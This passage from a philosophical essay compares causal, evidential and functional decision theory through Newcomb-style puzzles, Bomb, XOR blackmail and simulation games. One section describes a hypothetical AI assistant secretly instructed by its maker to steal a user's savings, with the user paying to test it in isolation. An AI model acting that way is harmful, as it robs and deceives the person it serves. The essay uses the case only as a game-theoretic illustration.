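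One can still argue that Newcomb's problem deserves more weight because it is more common. Another commenter cited an essay by Soares, which claims that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere because people constantly judge one another's character and act on those judgments, whereas vengeful demons are rare. I find this plausible. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with, so they may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Such an agent would pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, but would still take both boxes from a predictor she had no feelings about.

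### A simulated population

Topper tried to settle the question with a computer simulation of natural selection. It began with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In every generation, each agent played the transparent-box problem 100 times against a predictor that was 99 percent accurate. The large prize was 10,000 units and the small one 1,000. The program then copied 1 percent of the agents, with high earners more likely to reproduce, and removed 1 percent, with low earners more likely to die. It also reassigned 0.1 percent of them to a random type.

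Within 100 generations, the FDT agents had taken over. They spread so fast that even when the population started with only CDT agents, FDT agents had taken over after 200 generations, since random reassignment supplied the first few.

Topper next drew both prizes at random from 1 to 1,000,000, keeping the large one larger, and drew the predictor's accuracy at random between 50 and 100 percent. In three of the first six runs, FDT agents quickly came to dominate. The lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9 percent. In games where leaving the small prize doesn't raise expected winnings, FDT agents take both boxes too, so neither type has an advantage. The accuracy threshold derived above implies that leaving the small prize should raise expected winnings in about 61 percent of such random games, so three out of six is roughly as expected.

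With the original prizes, an FDT agent could expect 9,910 units a game and a CDT agent 1,100, so there was little doubt that FDT agents would win once the program copied agents according to their earnings. The simulation confirms that one-boxers prosper when agents face only the transparent-box problem, but Schwarz could accept that without changing his mind. Two-boxers would have taken over if the agents had played Newcomb's Revenge instead. The simulation also left out the kind of agent Schwarz would build, one that follows CDT but cares about other people.

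### Good dispositions and rational acts

A two-boxer can grant that it is good to be the kind of person who leaves the thousand dollars but deny that leaving it is rational. Parfit took this kind of position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

MacAskill explains the distinction with chess. The winner is whoever checkmates the other king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to someone who follows rules of thumb about when to bring out the queen. What makes a move good is therefore a different question from how to choose moves. MacAskill proposes using CDT to separately evaluate acts, dispositions, rules and anything else we care to evaluate, an approach he calls Global CDT. On this view, the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, even though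 paying is the wrong act.

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Greene restates the idea in terms of plans: if following a plan had the highest expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should carry it out now. Gauthier's rule gives no answer until someone specifies the earlier time, because the best plan before the prediction was to leave the thousand, while the best plan a second after it was to take both boxes.

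Edward McClennen evaluates the choice from the moment when the agent actually made a resolution. His "resolute chooser" resolves to leave the thousand when she sees that this is the best plan, and she keeps that resolution when she faces the boxes. But if she first learns of the prediction when she is already looking at the boxes, she has made no resolution and takes both, as anyone who follows CDT would.

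Meacham replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. An agent should follow the strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. This is close to being updateless, but Greene finds a problem with the causal version. Adopting a one-boxing strategy can cause the predictor to fill the box only if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know what the date is. With a nearly perfect predictor, she would gain about a million dollars if the prediction is still to come and lose a thousand if it has already been made. She should therefore adopt the strategy only if she thinks the chance that it is still to come is more than about one in a thousand, and it is hard to see what she could base that probability on. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it depends on logical relations rather than time.

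Greene concludes from these attempts that decision theorists should work like pharmacologists, who give different treatments to similar patients and compare the results. Here the experiment is imaginary, and people disagree about what counts as the treatment. If it is the act, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more, but if it is the decision theory, a theory whose followers leave the thousand does much better.

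Greene tests theories on the grounds that rationality should not be a handicap. Among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best are presumably the most rational. A theory must also pass a second test, the *smoking lesion*, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Neither the agent's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so she should smoke if she likes smoking. A good theory must recommend smoking here and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

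This approach answers some of the objections to judging theories by their success. MacAskill objects that the best theory to follow depends on the world, that nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT, and that all three would be bad to hold in a place that burned their followers at the stake. Greene assumes there are no limits on computation and excludes rewards and punishments for holding a theory. But the results still depend on which problems we include, and Greene doubts that any theory is best in all of them.

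A causal version of this approach supports leaving the thousand dollars only if the predictor made its forecast late enough for the agent's way of deciding to affect it. If the forecast came before she was born, her decision theory can have no causal effect on it. Greene concludes that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent and would not measure how rationally she decides. Defenders of functional decision theory want her to leave the thousand in either case.

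Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys reasons why the best theory should settle which act is rational, including arguments that we should first evaluate ways of deliberating and then act on a beneficial one, even against our present preferences. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, gives a related argument in his comments on MacAskill's critique. If followers of CDT and EDT could choose a procedure for their later decisions, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, while followers of FDT would choose FDT. Demski thinks that the best procedure should recommend the best policy, and the best policy the best act. MacAskill's separate verdicts conflict with this requirement, though a two-boxer can reject it.

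### Bomb

An agent who leaves the thousand dollars on principle gives up little. MacAskill constructed a case called *Bomb* in which an agent who acts on the same principle must give up their life.

An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take, while Left is free. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a live bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right. It erred only once in a trillion trillion cases. She can see a bomb in Left, and according to a note, the predictor expected her to take Right. If she takes Left, she will burn slowly to death. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice will not affect her reputation or anyone else's predictions.

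Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100, while a follower of FDT takes Left and burns to death. To see why, suppose that the prediction was about what she would do on seeing a bomb, that she would take Left if there were no bomb in it, and that dying this way would be as bad for her as losing $10 million.

| On seeing a bomb, she would take | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected cost |
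|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Bomb in Left; she pays $100 | Left is empty; she pays nothing | Almost exactly $100 |
| Left | Left is empty; she pays nothing | Bomb in Left; she burns to death | A hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar |

Out of a trillion trillion people disposed to take Left, we can expect one to die and the rest to save $100 each. The other policy would be better only if dying were worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People accept far greater risks of death when they drive across town to save $100.

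Bomb has the same structure as the variant in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box, where the best policy occasionally leaves her with nothing. An agent who leaves the thousand in the usual transparent-box problem still gets a million, whereas one who follows the best policy in Bomb dies and gets nothing in return.

MacAskill thinks the case is decisive because FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would get her should choose the act with the highest payoff. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and she has none. He adds that we could state a similar principle for people who are nearly certain, in case someone objects that nobody should be completely certain about a bomb.

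Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can reject one-boxing without appealing to Bomb. An agent who sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other knows what each act would get her, so the principle requires her to take both. It also requires the hitchhiker not to pay the driver. Bomb makes the principle harder to deny, but people who would pay the driver have already denied it.

Demski replies that critics judge the bet after learning its outcome. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers all the cases in which people who would take Left find it empty. Given the probabilities in the story, taking Left is the better policy. Someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and decides that it was a bad bet. More generally, Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should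 say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge those agents across all the situations that process could produce.

MacAskill had anticipated part of this reply. Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should order avocado, which is absurd. This objection fails because, as Demski points out, the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to order whichever she turned out to prefer, and an updateless agent would follow that policy.

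The gambling analogy has a weakness, because a gambler who has lost can do nothing about it, while the woman in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski can answer that a predictor would have foreseen her backing out, so people who would back out never get the favourable bet. But this is the argument from precommitment again. It explains why she should have wanted to be unable to back out, but it doesn't obviously explain why she shouldn't back out now.

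Another commenter on MacAskill's critique asked what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, an updateless agent can take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, and nobody burns. If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, she can take Left at no risk and keep the real box empty. A selfish agent would not care about keeping the real box empty, because that would only help someone else, and would take Right in case she was real. The commenter conceded that updateless theories can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, since they rank whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me".

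Our reaction to Bomb may also depend partly on the predictor's stated error rate. Nobody who saw the bomb would believe that the predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. If the chooser values her life at $10 million, Right is the better policy once the error rate exceeds about one in 100,000, and followers of FDT would then take Right as well. So part of the horror at taking Left may come from doubting an error rate that we are supposed to accept. I don't think all of it does, because someone who fully accepted the rate and took Left would still be choosing to burn to death to save $100 that she will never get to spend.

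Gauthier's 1993 revision of his view suggests a middle position. He came to think that one should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. The hitchhiker who pays is better off than she would have been without her plan, since she would probably have died. The agent who leaves the thousand and keeps the million is also better off. The woman facing the bomb is not better off for carrying out her plan, so she may take Right. The predictor would foresee this and plant the bomb, so people who follow the revised rule will nearly always pay the $100. That seems to me a reasonable price for never having to burn, but the rule still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs in the other two cases. Greene notes that it also gives up the advantage of carrying out threats.

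### Commitment instead of rationality

Both sides might be right if they are answering different questions. Elias Schmied develops this idea in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which appeared on 8 July 2026. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can help, so Schmied argues that we should now make one general commitment, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to doing. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory would be the study of how to make our future selves act irrationally when that benefits us.

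On this reading, the hitchhiker can agree that paying is irrational and still pay because she is committed. Someone who has made the great commitment would also take Left in Bomb. Schmied imagines her reaching for the other box and finding that she can't betray her past self. The view is meant to match FDT's recommendations without claiming that burning to death is rational or that her choice affects the past. Schmied thinks people can make such a commitment by ordinary mental effort, much as deciding at night to get up early can get someone out of bed in the morning.

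The proposal clears away some of the disagreement. MacAskill had already objected that FDT and CDT address different questions, and many of the arguments above are more convincing as advice about what kind of person to become. But I doubt the proposal can support everything FDT recommends.

A causal decision theorist has a reason to commit herself only where the commitment can affect later predictions. If the predictor has already examined her, committing now will cost her a thousand dollars without any benefit. She should therefore exempt such cases from her commitment, but a follower of FDT would not. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has predicted our earlier selves accurately enough to tell the two commitments apart. That may be true in practice, but the philosophical dispute is partly about the exempted cases.

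Schmied also calls the great commitment "tautologically" good. It is a tautology that we should make whatever commitments are good to make, but we can't infer from this which commitments those are. In a world full of Newcomb's Revenge, the good commitment would be to two-box.

The hardest case is an agent who sees the million and wants the thousand as well. If her commitment makes it impossible to take the thousand, she is Schwarz's automaton and has no decision to make. If she leaves it because she now cares about being loyal to her past self, her preferences have changed, and CDT may recommend leaving it too. Commitment theory describes both of these agents well, but the transparent-box problem is about a third agent, who can take the thousand and cares only about money. We still need to know whether she should take it.

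Schmied says that the proposal "ultimately fails because no one can actually avoid metaphysics". In a reply to a reader, Schmied prefers an updateless form of EDT. The series *Decision theory and metaphysics* presents commitment theory as a place to start and argues that the full view makes no sense without claims about what exists and what our choices determine.

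## In what sense the choice influences the prediction

An agent who leaves the $1,000 because the forecast "depended" on what she would do has to explain what "depended" means. The forecast came first, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no signal travels back to it from her choice. They understand the dependence as a relation broader than causation but narrower than correlation, and they use calculators to explain it.

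### Two calculators

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. The table compares this with three more familiar relations.

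| Relation | Example | If things had gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| One event causes the other | A scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays | A different display would have led to a different note |
| One event is only evidence of the other | A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo happen to be the same pink | If the Paris one had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink |
| The events share a cause | A bad batch of plastic cracks the same key on two calculators | Repairing one key would leave the other cracked |
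| The events subjunctively depend on one function | Two calculators add the same numbers | If the sum had come to something else, both would have displayed it |

These relations overlap. Causes are usually evidence of their effects, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Most calculators also share a cause, since their builders learned the same arithmetic. But if humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

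A good predictor has some model of the agent, perhaps a mental picture, notes on paper or a computer simulation. The model and the agent are like the two calculators, because both work out what her decision procedure yields when she sees a full box.

The lesion in the smoking problem, by contrast, causes both cancer and a taste for smoking but doesn't work out what anyone will decide. To illustrate the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two bonds. One would commit her to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, and the other to not smoking before any cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first and decline the second, because only the first improves her prospects.

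Even by causal standards, a predictor differs from the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. But the comparison doesn't show that an agent who hasn't committed to a choice in advance influences anything by deciding after the prediction is made.

### What is left to influence

Once the agent sees the million, her choice, as a physical event, controls only a thousand dollars and the predictor's record.

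Making the boxes transparent reverses some of the relations between prediction and choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that the prediction then has a causal effect on the choice, because the player sees the result before choosing. The contents of B also become evidence about her choice, whereas with B closed her choice was evidence about its contents. If she had thought herself equally likely to take or leave the thousand, seeing a full box should make her 99 percent confident that she will leave it.

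Functional decision theorists answer that her choice determines which policy the predictor forecast, without changing the past. The forecast depended on what her decision procedure outputs when she sees a full box, and she is now working out that output.

Her choice can reasonably be said to settle the prediction, because her reasons for leaving the thousand also explain the forecast. Her procedure consists of weighing her options, and it yields "take only B" because that option comes out best. In this she differs from someone adding 6288 and 1048, who works out the answer but doesn't choose it. This does not establish that she should give up a thousand dollars, and there are rival accounts of her position.

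### If the predictor runs a simulation

Neal thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail, along with the room she is in. This much detail is needed because her choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks mid-calculation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that view the simulation is conscious too, so someone deliberating about the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

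In this situation, even under CDT, the agent should one-box when B is closed. If she is real, taking only B costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" only B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the expected gain from one-boxing is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing would still be better if the chance of being the simulation were only slightly above one in a thousand. The simulated agent decides before the predictor fills the box, so her choice doesn't influence the past.

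The argument requires the simulated agent to care how much money the real one gets, since the simulation will probably end soon after she decides. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care about someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to hers, especially when she may be that person.

That argument concerns a closed box. Neal discusses visible boxes separately and calls such scenarios "not entirely coherent" because no prediction could be correct for the contrary agent, a difficulty that Drescher's rule removes. He also notes that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely recommend taking both boxes in these scenarios.

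Under Drescher's rule, the simulation argument extends to visible boxes. To find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the predictor has to show the simulated agent a full box. So an agent who sees the million can't infer that the *real* box is full, because she may be the simulated one.

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation per game and is 99 percent accurate. The simulated agent always sees a full box. The real agent sees a full box in 99 games out of 100 if she would leave the thousand, and in one game out of 100 if she would take it. An agent who sees a full box is therefore the simulation with probability 1/1.99 (about 50 percent) if she would leave the thousand, and 1/1.01 (about 99 percent) if she would take it. Both probabilities are far above one in a thousand, so a causal decision theorist who cares about the real participant should leave the thousand. An evidential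 decision theorist should too, because even after she sees the money, her choice is still evidence about what is in the real box.

This is the most conservative defence of one-boxing with transparent boxes, since one can accept it without giving up CDT. But an agent who cares only about herself will still take both boxes, as a selfish agent facing *Bomb* would take the safe box in case she was real. The defence also fails if the predictor makes the prediction without creating another mind. The driver in the hitchhiker problem only reads a face, so the hitchhiker at the cash machine has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation in his head.

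Neal complicates the view that the agent and her simulations are a single decision-maker. If the predictor runs three simulations of an agent facing a closed box and follows the majority, one dissenter makes no difference. The agent then does best by one-boxing with a probability of about 99.98 percent and otherwise taking both boxes. Her expected gain over always one-boxing is only eight cents, and it arises because the copies sometimes choose differently. A functional agent could accept this if her procedure can output probabilities instead of a definite act.

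### If the choice only reveals a disposition

A predictor can do fairly well with much cruder methods that don't model anyone's deliberation. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose religion, reading and education differ. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time, perhaps because it has seen the church membership lists, the library's lending records or everyone's bowling scores. A resident's background influences both how she reasons about the boxes and which group the predictor puts her in, so her choice and the prediction share a cause. On this account, her choice reveals what kind of person she is but doesn't influence the prediction. She should therefore take both boxes, for the same reason that she should smoke in the lesion problem.

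Neal supports this with a more general argument. If the agent knew exactly which causes linked her choice to the prediction, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever those causes were. So she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

The argument challenges evidential decision theorists, who would take both boxes once they knew everything. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that knowledge changes the problem, because an act can be evidence of what is in the box before the agent learns the details but not afterwards. A functional decision theorist can instead deny that she would take both boxes if she knew everything. Knowing every relevant cause would tell her what is in box B, which turns her problem into the transparent-box problem, where she also leaves the thousand.

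Functional decision theorists should nevertheless agree with Neal about the bowling scores. A forecast based on them would have been the same if the agent's procedure had yielded something else. So the low accuracy threshold derived earlier, about 50.03 percent, applies only when the predictor is accurate because it tracks her procedure. If an equally accurate predictor relies on bowling scores, she should take both boxes.

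In practice the two kinds of predictor are hard to separate. The predictor learned what good bowlers do by watching other bowlers choose. If those bowlers reasoned exactly as the agent does, her procedure helped produce the records the forecast is based on. It is unclear how much the forecast depends on her procedure if they reasoned only roughly as she does. Levinstein and Soares (2020) concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

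In Neal's "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, filling B for the whole population if most people in it would one-box and for nobody otherwise. An agent who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority does. Yet within any one population, two-boxers always end up with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing. FDT's recommendation depends on how many people run a procedure close enough to the agent's, and the theory has no way to count them yet.

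### XOR blackmail

A case called *XOR blackmail* shows more clearly why a choice can be good news about something without influencing it. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

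- she has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter
- she has termites, and she would not pay on receiving the letter

The letter explains this rule. Suppose it arrives, and the predictor never makes mistakes. Should she pay?

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | The letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter comes; she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 | The letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 |

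An evidential decision theorist pays. Given that she has the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them, so paying looks $999,000 better. Anyone who surveyed only people who received the letter would find the same difference.

But the survey is misleading, because willingness to pay affects who gets a letter but not who has termites. If one house in ten has them, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for people who would refuse. The difference is the money they give the predictor. Levinstein and Soares call the correlation between paying and having no termites spurious.

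Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a homeowner has termites, receives the letter and refuses. The causal decision theorist holds that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the predictor would have been wrong. The functional decision theorist holds that the letter would never have come, though she would still have had termites.

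On the functional view, a choice can influence what a forecast causes, but nothing else. In the blackmail case, the forecast determines only whether a letter goes out, while in the transparent-box problem it determines whether the box contains a million dollars. Someone can therefore consistently leave the thousand but refuse to pay the blackmailer, even though leaving the thousand and paying the blackmailer are both correlated with being rich.

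### Using the box to forecast the stock market

A trick with the stock market tests the same distinction with visible boxes. Suppose the market is equally likely to rise or fall today, and the predictor is 99 percent accurate even about choices that depend on such events. Before looking at the boxes, the agent lets a machine choose for her. If B is full, the machine waits until the market closes, then takes only B if the market rose and both boxes if it fell. If B is empty, the machine takes both boxes.

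At noon she sees the million. This is a sign, with 99 percent probability, that the machine will leave the thousand and therefore that the market will rise. An empty box would have been an equally good sign of a fall. She now knows something valuable about the market, but she hasn't influenced it. Her plan influenced only whether she would find B full on a day when the market was going to rise.

The information costs her about $490,000 on average, because with the machine she can expect $500,505 from the boxes, compared with $990,010 if she always left the thousand on seeing a full box. If the market moves by 1 percent, she would have to bet about $50 million on its direction to make up the difference.

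An evidential decision theorist who owns shares might use the machine for a worse reason. Suppose she sees the full box in the morning and only then considers installing it. The predictor would have foreseen the machine, so on days when she installs it, a full box nearly always means that the market will rise. If she takes both boxes without it, the chance of a rise stays at 50 percent. She will therefore install the machine if a rise would be worth more than about $2,020 to her, even though the machine cannot affect share prices. The homeowner makes the same mistake when she pays the blackmailer. A functional decision theorist with the same shares leaves the thousand without using the machine, because it would only reduce her chance of finding B full.

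The trick also limits the idea that a choice merely reveals a disposition. A predictor that knew only the agent's character might foresee that she would use the machine, but not the closing price, so it would be right about half the time. A full box is evidence about the market only if the prediction tracks what will actually happen to the thousand dollars. Whether any predictor could do that is doubtful, but if one did, the agent's disposition alone would not explain what she saw.

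### Imagining an output the procedure does not give

FDT has a technical gap in how it evaluates the options an agent rejects. Suppose an agent's procedure outputs "take only B" when she sees a full box. That output is logically necessary, just as 6288 plus 1048 must equal 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to ask what would happen if the procedure gave an output it cannot give.

In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so "if the procedure yielded 'take both', the box would be empty" and "if the procedure yielded 'take both', the box would be full" are both true. The agent needs a way to accept the first statement and reject the second. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises *counterpossibles* and have no agreed theory of them.

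Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent could avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a *different* procedure, which is at least possible. But the predictor modelled the procedure she actually has. For the prediction to match her imagined act, she would have to suppose that the predictor expected her actual procedure to behave like the replacement, which reintroduces the impossibility.

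Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved claim were false, even though the claim may turn out to be a necessary truth. People can also think sensibly about how others' predictions of them would differ if they were going to act differently, and an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) needs little more than that. This is a fair defence of such reasoning, but not a definition of it. Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent a ready-made graph of what depends on what, and say that learning such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Causal decision theorists also need a graph, but Pearl has explained how to learn theirs.

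The *mechanised causal graphs* that MacDermott and colleagues use fill part of the gap. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event, such as the prediction, the act and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each event, representing the mechanism that determines how that event depends on the others. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule, and an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction.

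In such a graph, an accurate prediction depends on the agent's rule and not directly on her act. Seeing the full box therefore screens off her act from the money, but an updateless agent can still connect her rule with the money.

An updateless causal agent can handle the transparent boxes without counterpossibles, but a functional agent needs them in a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the logical dependence between such programs.

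MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only correlations between rules and outcomes. It should also correctly refuse to pay the blackmailer, because before any letter arrives, a rule of paying is no evidence about termites. They think it disagrees with FDT only on problems whose definitions philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion.

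No graph can settle whether an agent who already sees the million should treat her rule as something she can still choose. The arrow to the prediction starts from the rule she had when the predictor examined her, but she makes her decision later. Critics may say that an agent who follows functional decision theory and ignores this is deluded about what she controls.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if the functional agent is deluded, so is every causal decision theorist in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature allow the causal decision theorist only one act, yet she still chooses by imagining several. If it makes sense for her to imagine moving her hand differently, it should also make sense for a functional agent to imagine her decision procedure producing a different output.

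The reply shows that one-boxers can't be refuted only by pointing out that the forecast is already fixed, since in a deterministic world the agent's act is fixed too. But the two cases differ somewhat, because a different hand movement would contradict the past or the laws of physics, while a different output from the same procedure and input would contradict logic. Causal decision theorists can also test the effects of hand movements by observing many of them, but nobody can observe a procedure giving a different output for the same input.

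## When the predictor is a player with aims of its own

The transparent-box problem specifies the predictor's rule but not what the predictor gains by following it. The driver in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* has a motive. He is as selfish as the hitchhiker and does not want the trouble of suing her for the fare, so he takes her only if he expects her to pay unprompted.

A driver with a motive can change his rule when it no longer serves his aims. If nearly everyone pays, he may stop reading faces, and if hardly anyone pays, he may no longer slow down. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) observe in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that writers on Newcomb's problem usually hold the predictor's behaviour fixed, whereas in their own model both players choose.

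### What influence over a player requires

Suppose one player acts and another then responds. If the response is to influence the earlier act without causing it, four conditions have to hold:

1. The first player forms an expectation of the response before acting.
2. The expectation tracks what this particular responder would do, and not only what people like her do.
3. The first player's best act varies with the expectation.
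4. Nothing the responder knows screens off the link between her response and the expectation.

A driver who rescues everyone out of kindness doesn't need to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay. A driver who picks up people in good shoes, because such people usually pay, does expect her to pay, but he would expect this even if she were going to refuse. And a driver who loses nothing by taking a passenger may as well take her even when he thinks she probably won't pay.

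Whether the last condition holds depends partly on the player's decision theory. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, the link is screened off if she is an evidential decision theorist, but not if she is updateless. But even an updateless hitchhiker should conclude that her policy didn't influence the driver if she learns that he based his decision on her shoes.

### The hitchhiker's odds

Suppose the trip costs the driver $100 and the fare is $1,000. He then gains on average by driving her if he thinks she is more than 10 percent likely to pay. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. With probability *r* he reads her policy correctly, and he knows when he has done so. Otherwise he learns nothing specific about her and estimates her chance of paying from the share of hitchhikers who pay.

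| Share who pay | Whom he drives | Value of a policy of paying | Value of a policy of refusing | Paying is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only people he reads as payers | *r* × $999,000 | $0 | *r* is above zero |
| Above 10% | Everyone except people he reads as refusers | $999,000 | (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 | *r* is above 0.1% |

Where few people pay, the driver will give a hitchhiker a lift only if he can tell that she will pay. If he can read one hitchhiker in a hundred, a policy of paying is worth $9,990 to her, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Where most people pay, he will give her a lift unless he can tell that she will refuse. With the same one chance in a hundred, refusing saves her the $1,000 fare but lowers the expected value of rescue by $10,000. The two amounts are equal when *r*, the chance that he can read her, is 0.1 percent, which is the ratio of the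 fare to the value of her life.

Both rows take the share of hitchhikers who pay as given, although the other hitchhikers choose their policies too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a similar objection to Gauthier's argument that self-interested people should keep their agreements if others can partly see what they are disposed to do. Franssen says the argument may work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

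If every hitchhiker picks the better policy, the outcome depends on *r*. When *r* is above 0.1 percent, paying is better whatever the others do, so they all pay and the driver takes everyone. When *r* is only 0.05 percent, paying is better if few others pay and refusing is better if many do, so the share of payers settles at 10 percent, where the driver has no preference between taking and leaving a stranger he can't read. He then takes about half of these strangers, and payers and refusers alike can expect about $499,500. That amount would double if he could read twice as many faces. This mix of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone.

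The claim that any *r* above zero is enough holds for readings that are rare but certain, not for frequent, unreliable ones. Suppose the driver gets a hint about every hitchhiker, the hint is right 60 percent of the time, and one hitchhiker in twenty pays. A hint that she will pay raises his estimate from 5 percent to about 7 percent, so he drives on whatever her policy is. The hint would have to be right about 68 percent of the time to change his mind. If half of all hitchhikers paid, he would ignore a hint that she will refuse unless such hints were right more than 90 percent of the time.

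Evolutionary game theory contains a similar contrast. Earlier work found that a signal that fully reveals what an opponent wants can destabilise an equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone, even if players seldom receive the signal. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal never does this, however often players receive it.

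### If the driver has to pay to look

Kovařík and his colleagues let the predictor decide whether a prediction is worth its price. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run the assistant in isolation and find out what it will do.

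The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In the bad kind, Bobble very probably cheats, and Alice walks away without paying for the test. In the good one, she tests the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing, while Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. On average, Alice ends up $16,250 better off than if she walked away, and Bobble $25,000 better off.

Over a wide range of prices, the price of a test doesn't affect how often Alice tests. She tests five times out of six because that rate makes honesty and cheating equally profitable for Bobble. The price does affect how often Bobble cheats. If testing cost half as much, Bobble would cheat half as often.

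The same reasoning applies to the desert. Suppose reading a face costs the driver $7 worth of time and attention. In the good equilibrium, 93 percent of hitchhikers pay, and the driver reads one face in a thousand and takes everyone else on trust. If he read more faces, everyone would pay and he would be wasting his $7, and if he read fewer, nobody would pay. So the equilibrium sets the probability *r*, which the earlier calculation took as given, at exactly 0.1 percent, where hitchhikers are indifferent between paying and refusing.

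In the bad equilibrium, nobody pays, and the driver goes past without checking whether a hitchhiker would. A lone hitchhiker who would have paid gains nothing, because *r* is now zero. Her policy can't influence a driver who has stopped checking, even if he would predict her perfectly if he checked.

She therefore has a reason to make herself easy to read. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions that a player represented by a robot might make the robot easier to understand, or even help pay for the simulation, if he wants the other side's trust. People have easier methods. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) points out that although a blush may expose a liar, being known to blush can be a great advantage where trust is needed. His model explains how such a person could come to have a conscience. But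 someone with a conscience, like the caring agent Schwarz would build, can pay the driver without appealing to acausal influence.

### Leading from second place

Game theorists have long studied the advantage of committing first. In a leadership game, the leader commits to a strategy and the other player chooses the best reply to it. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in a Nash equilibrium without commitment.

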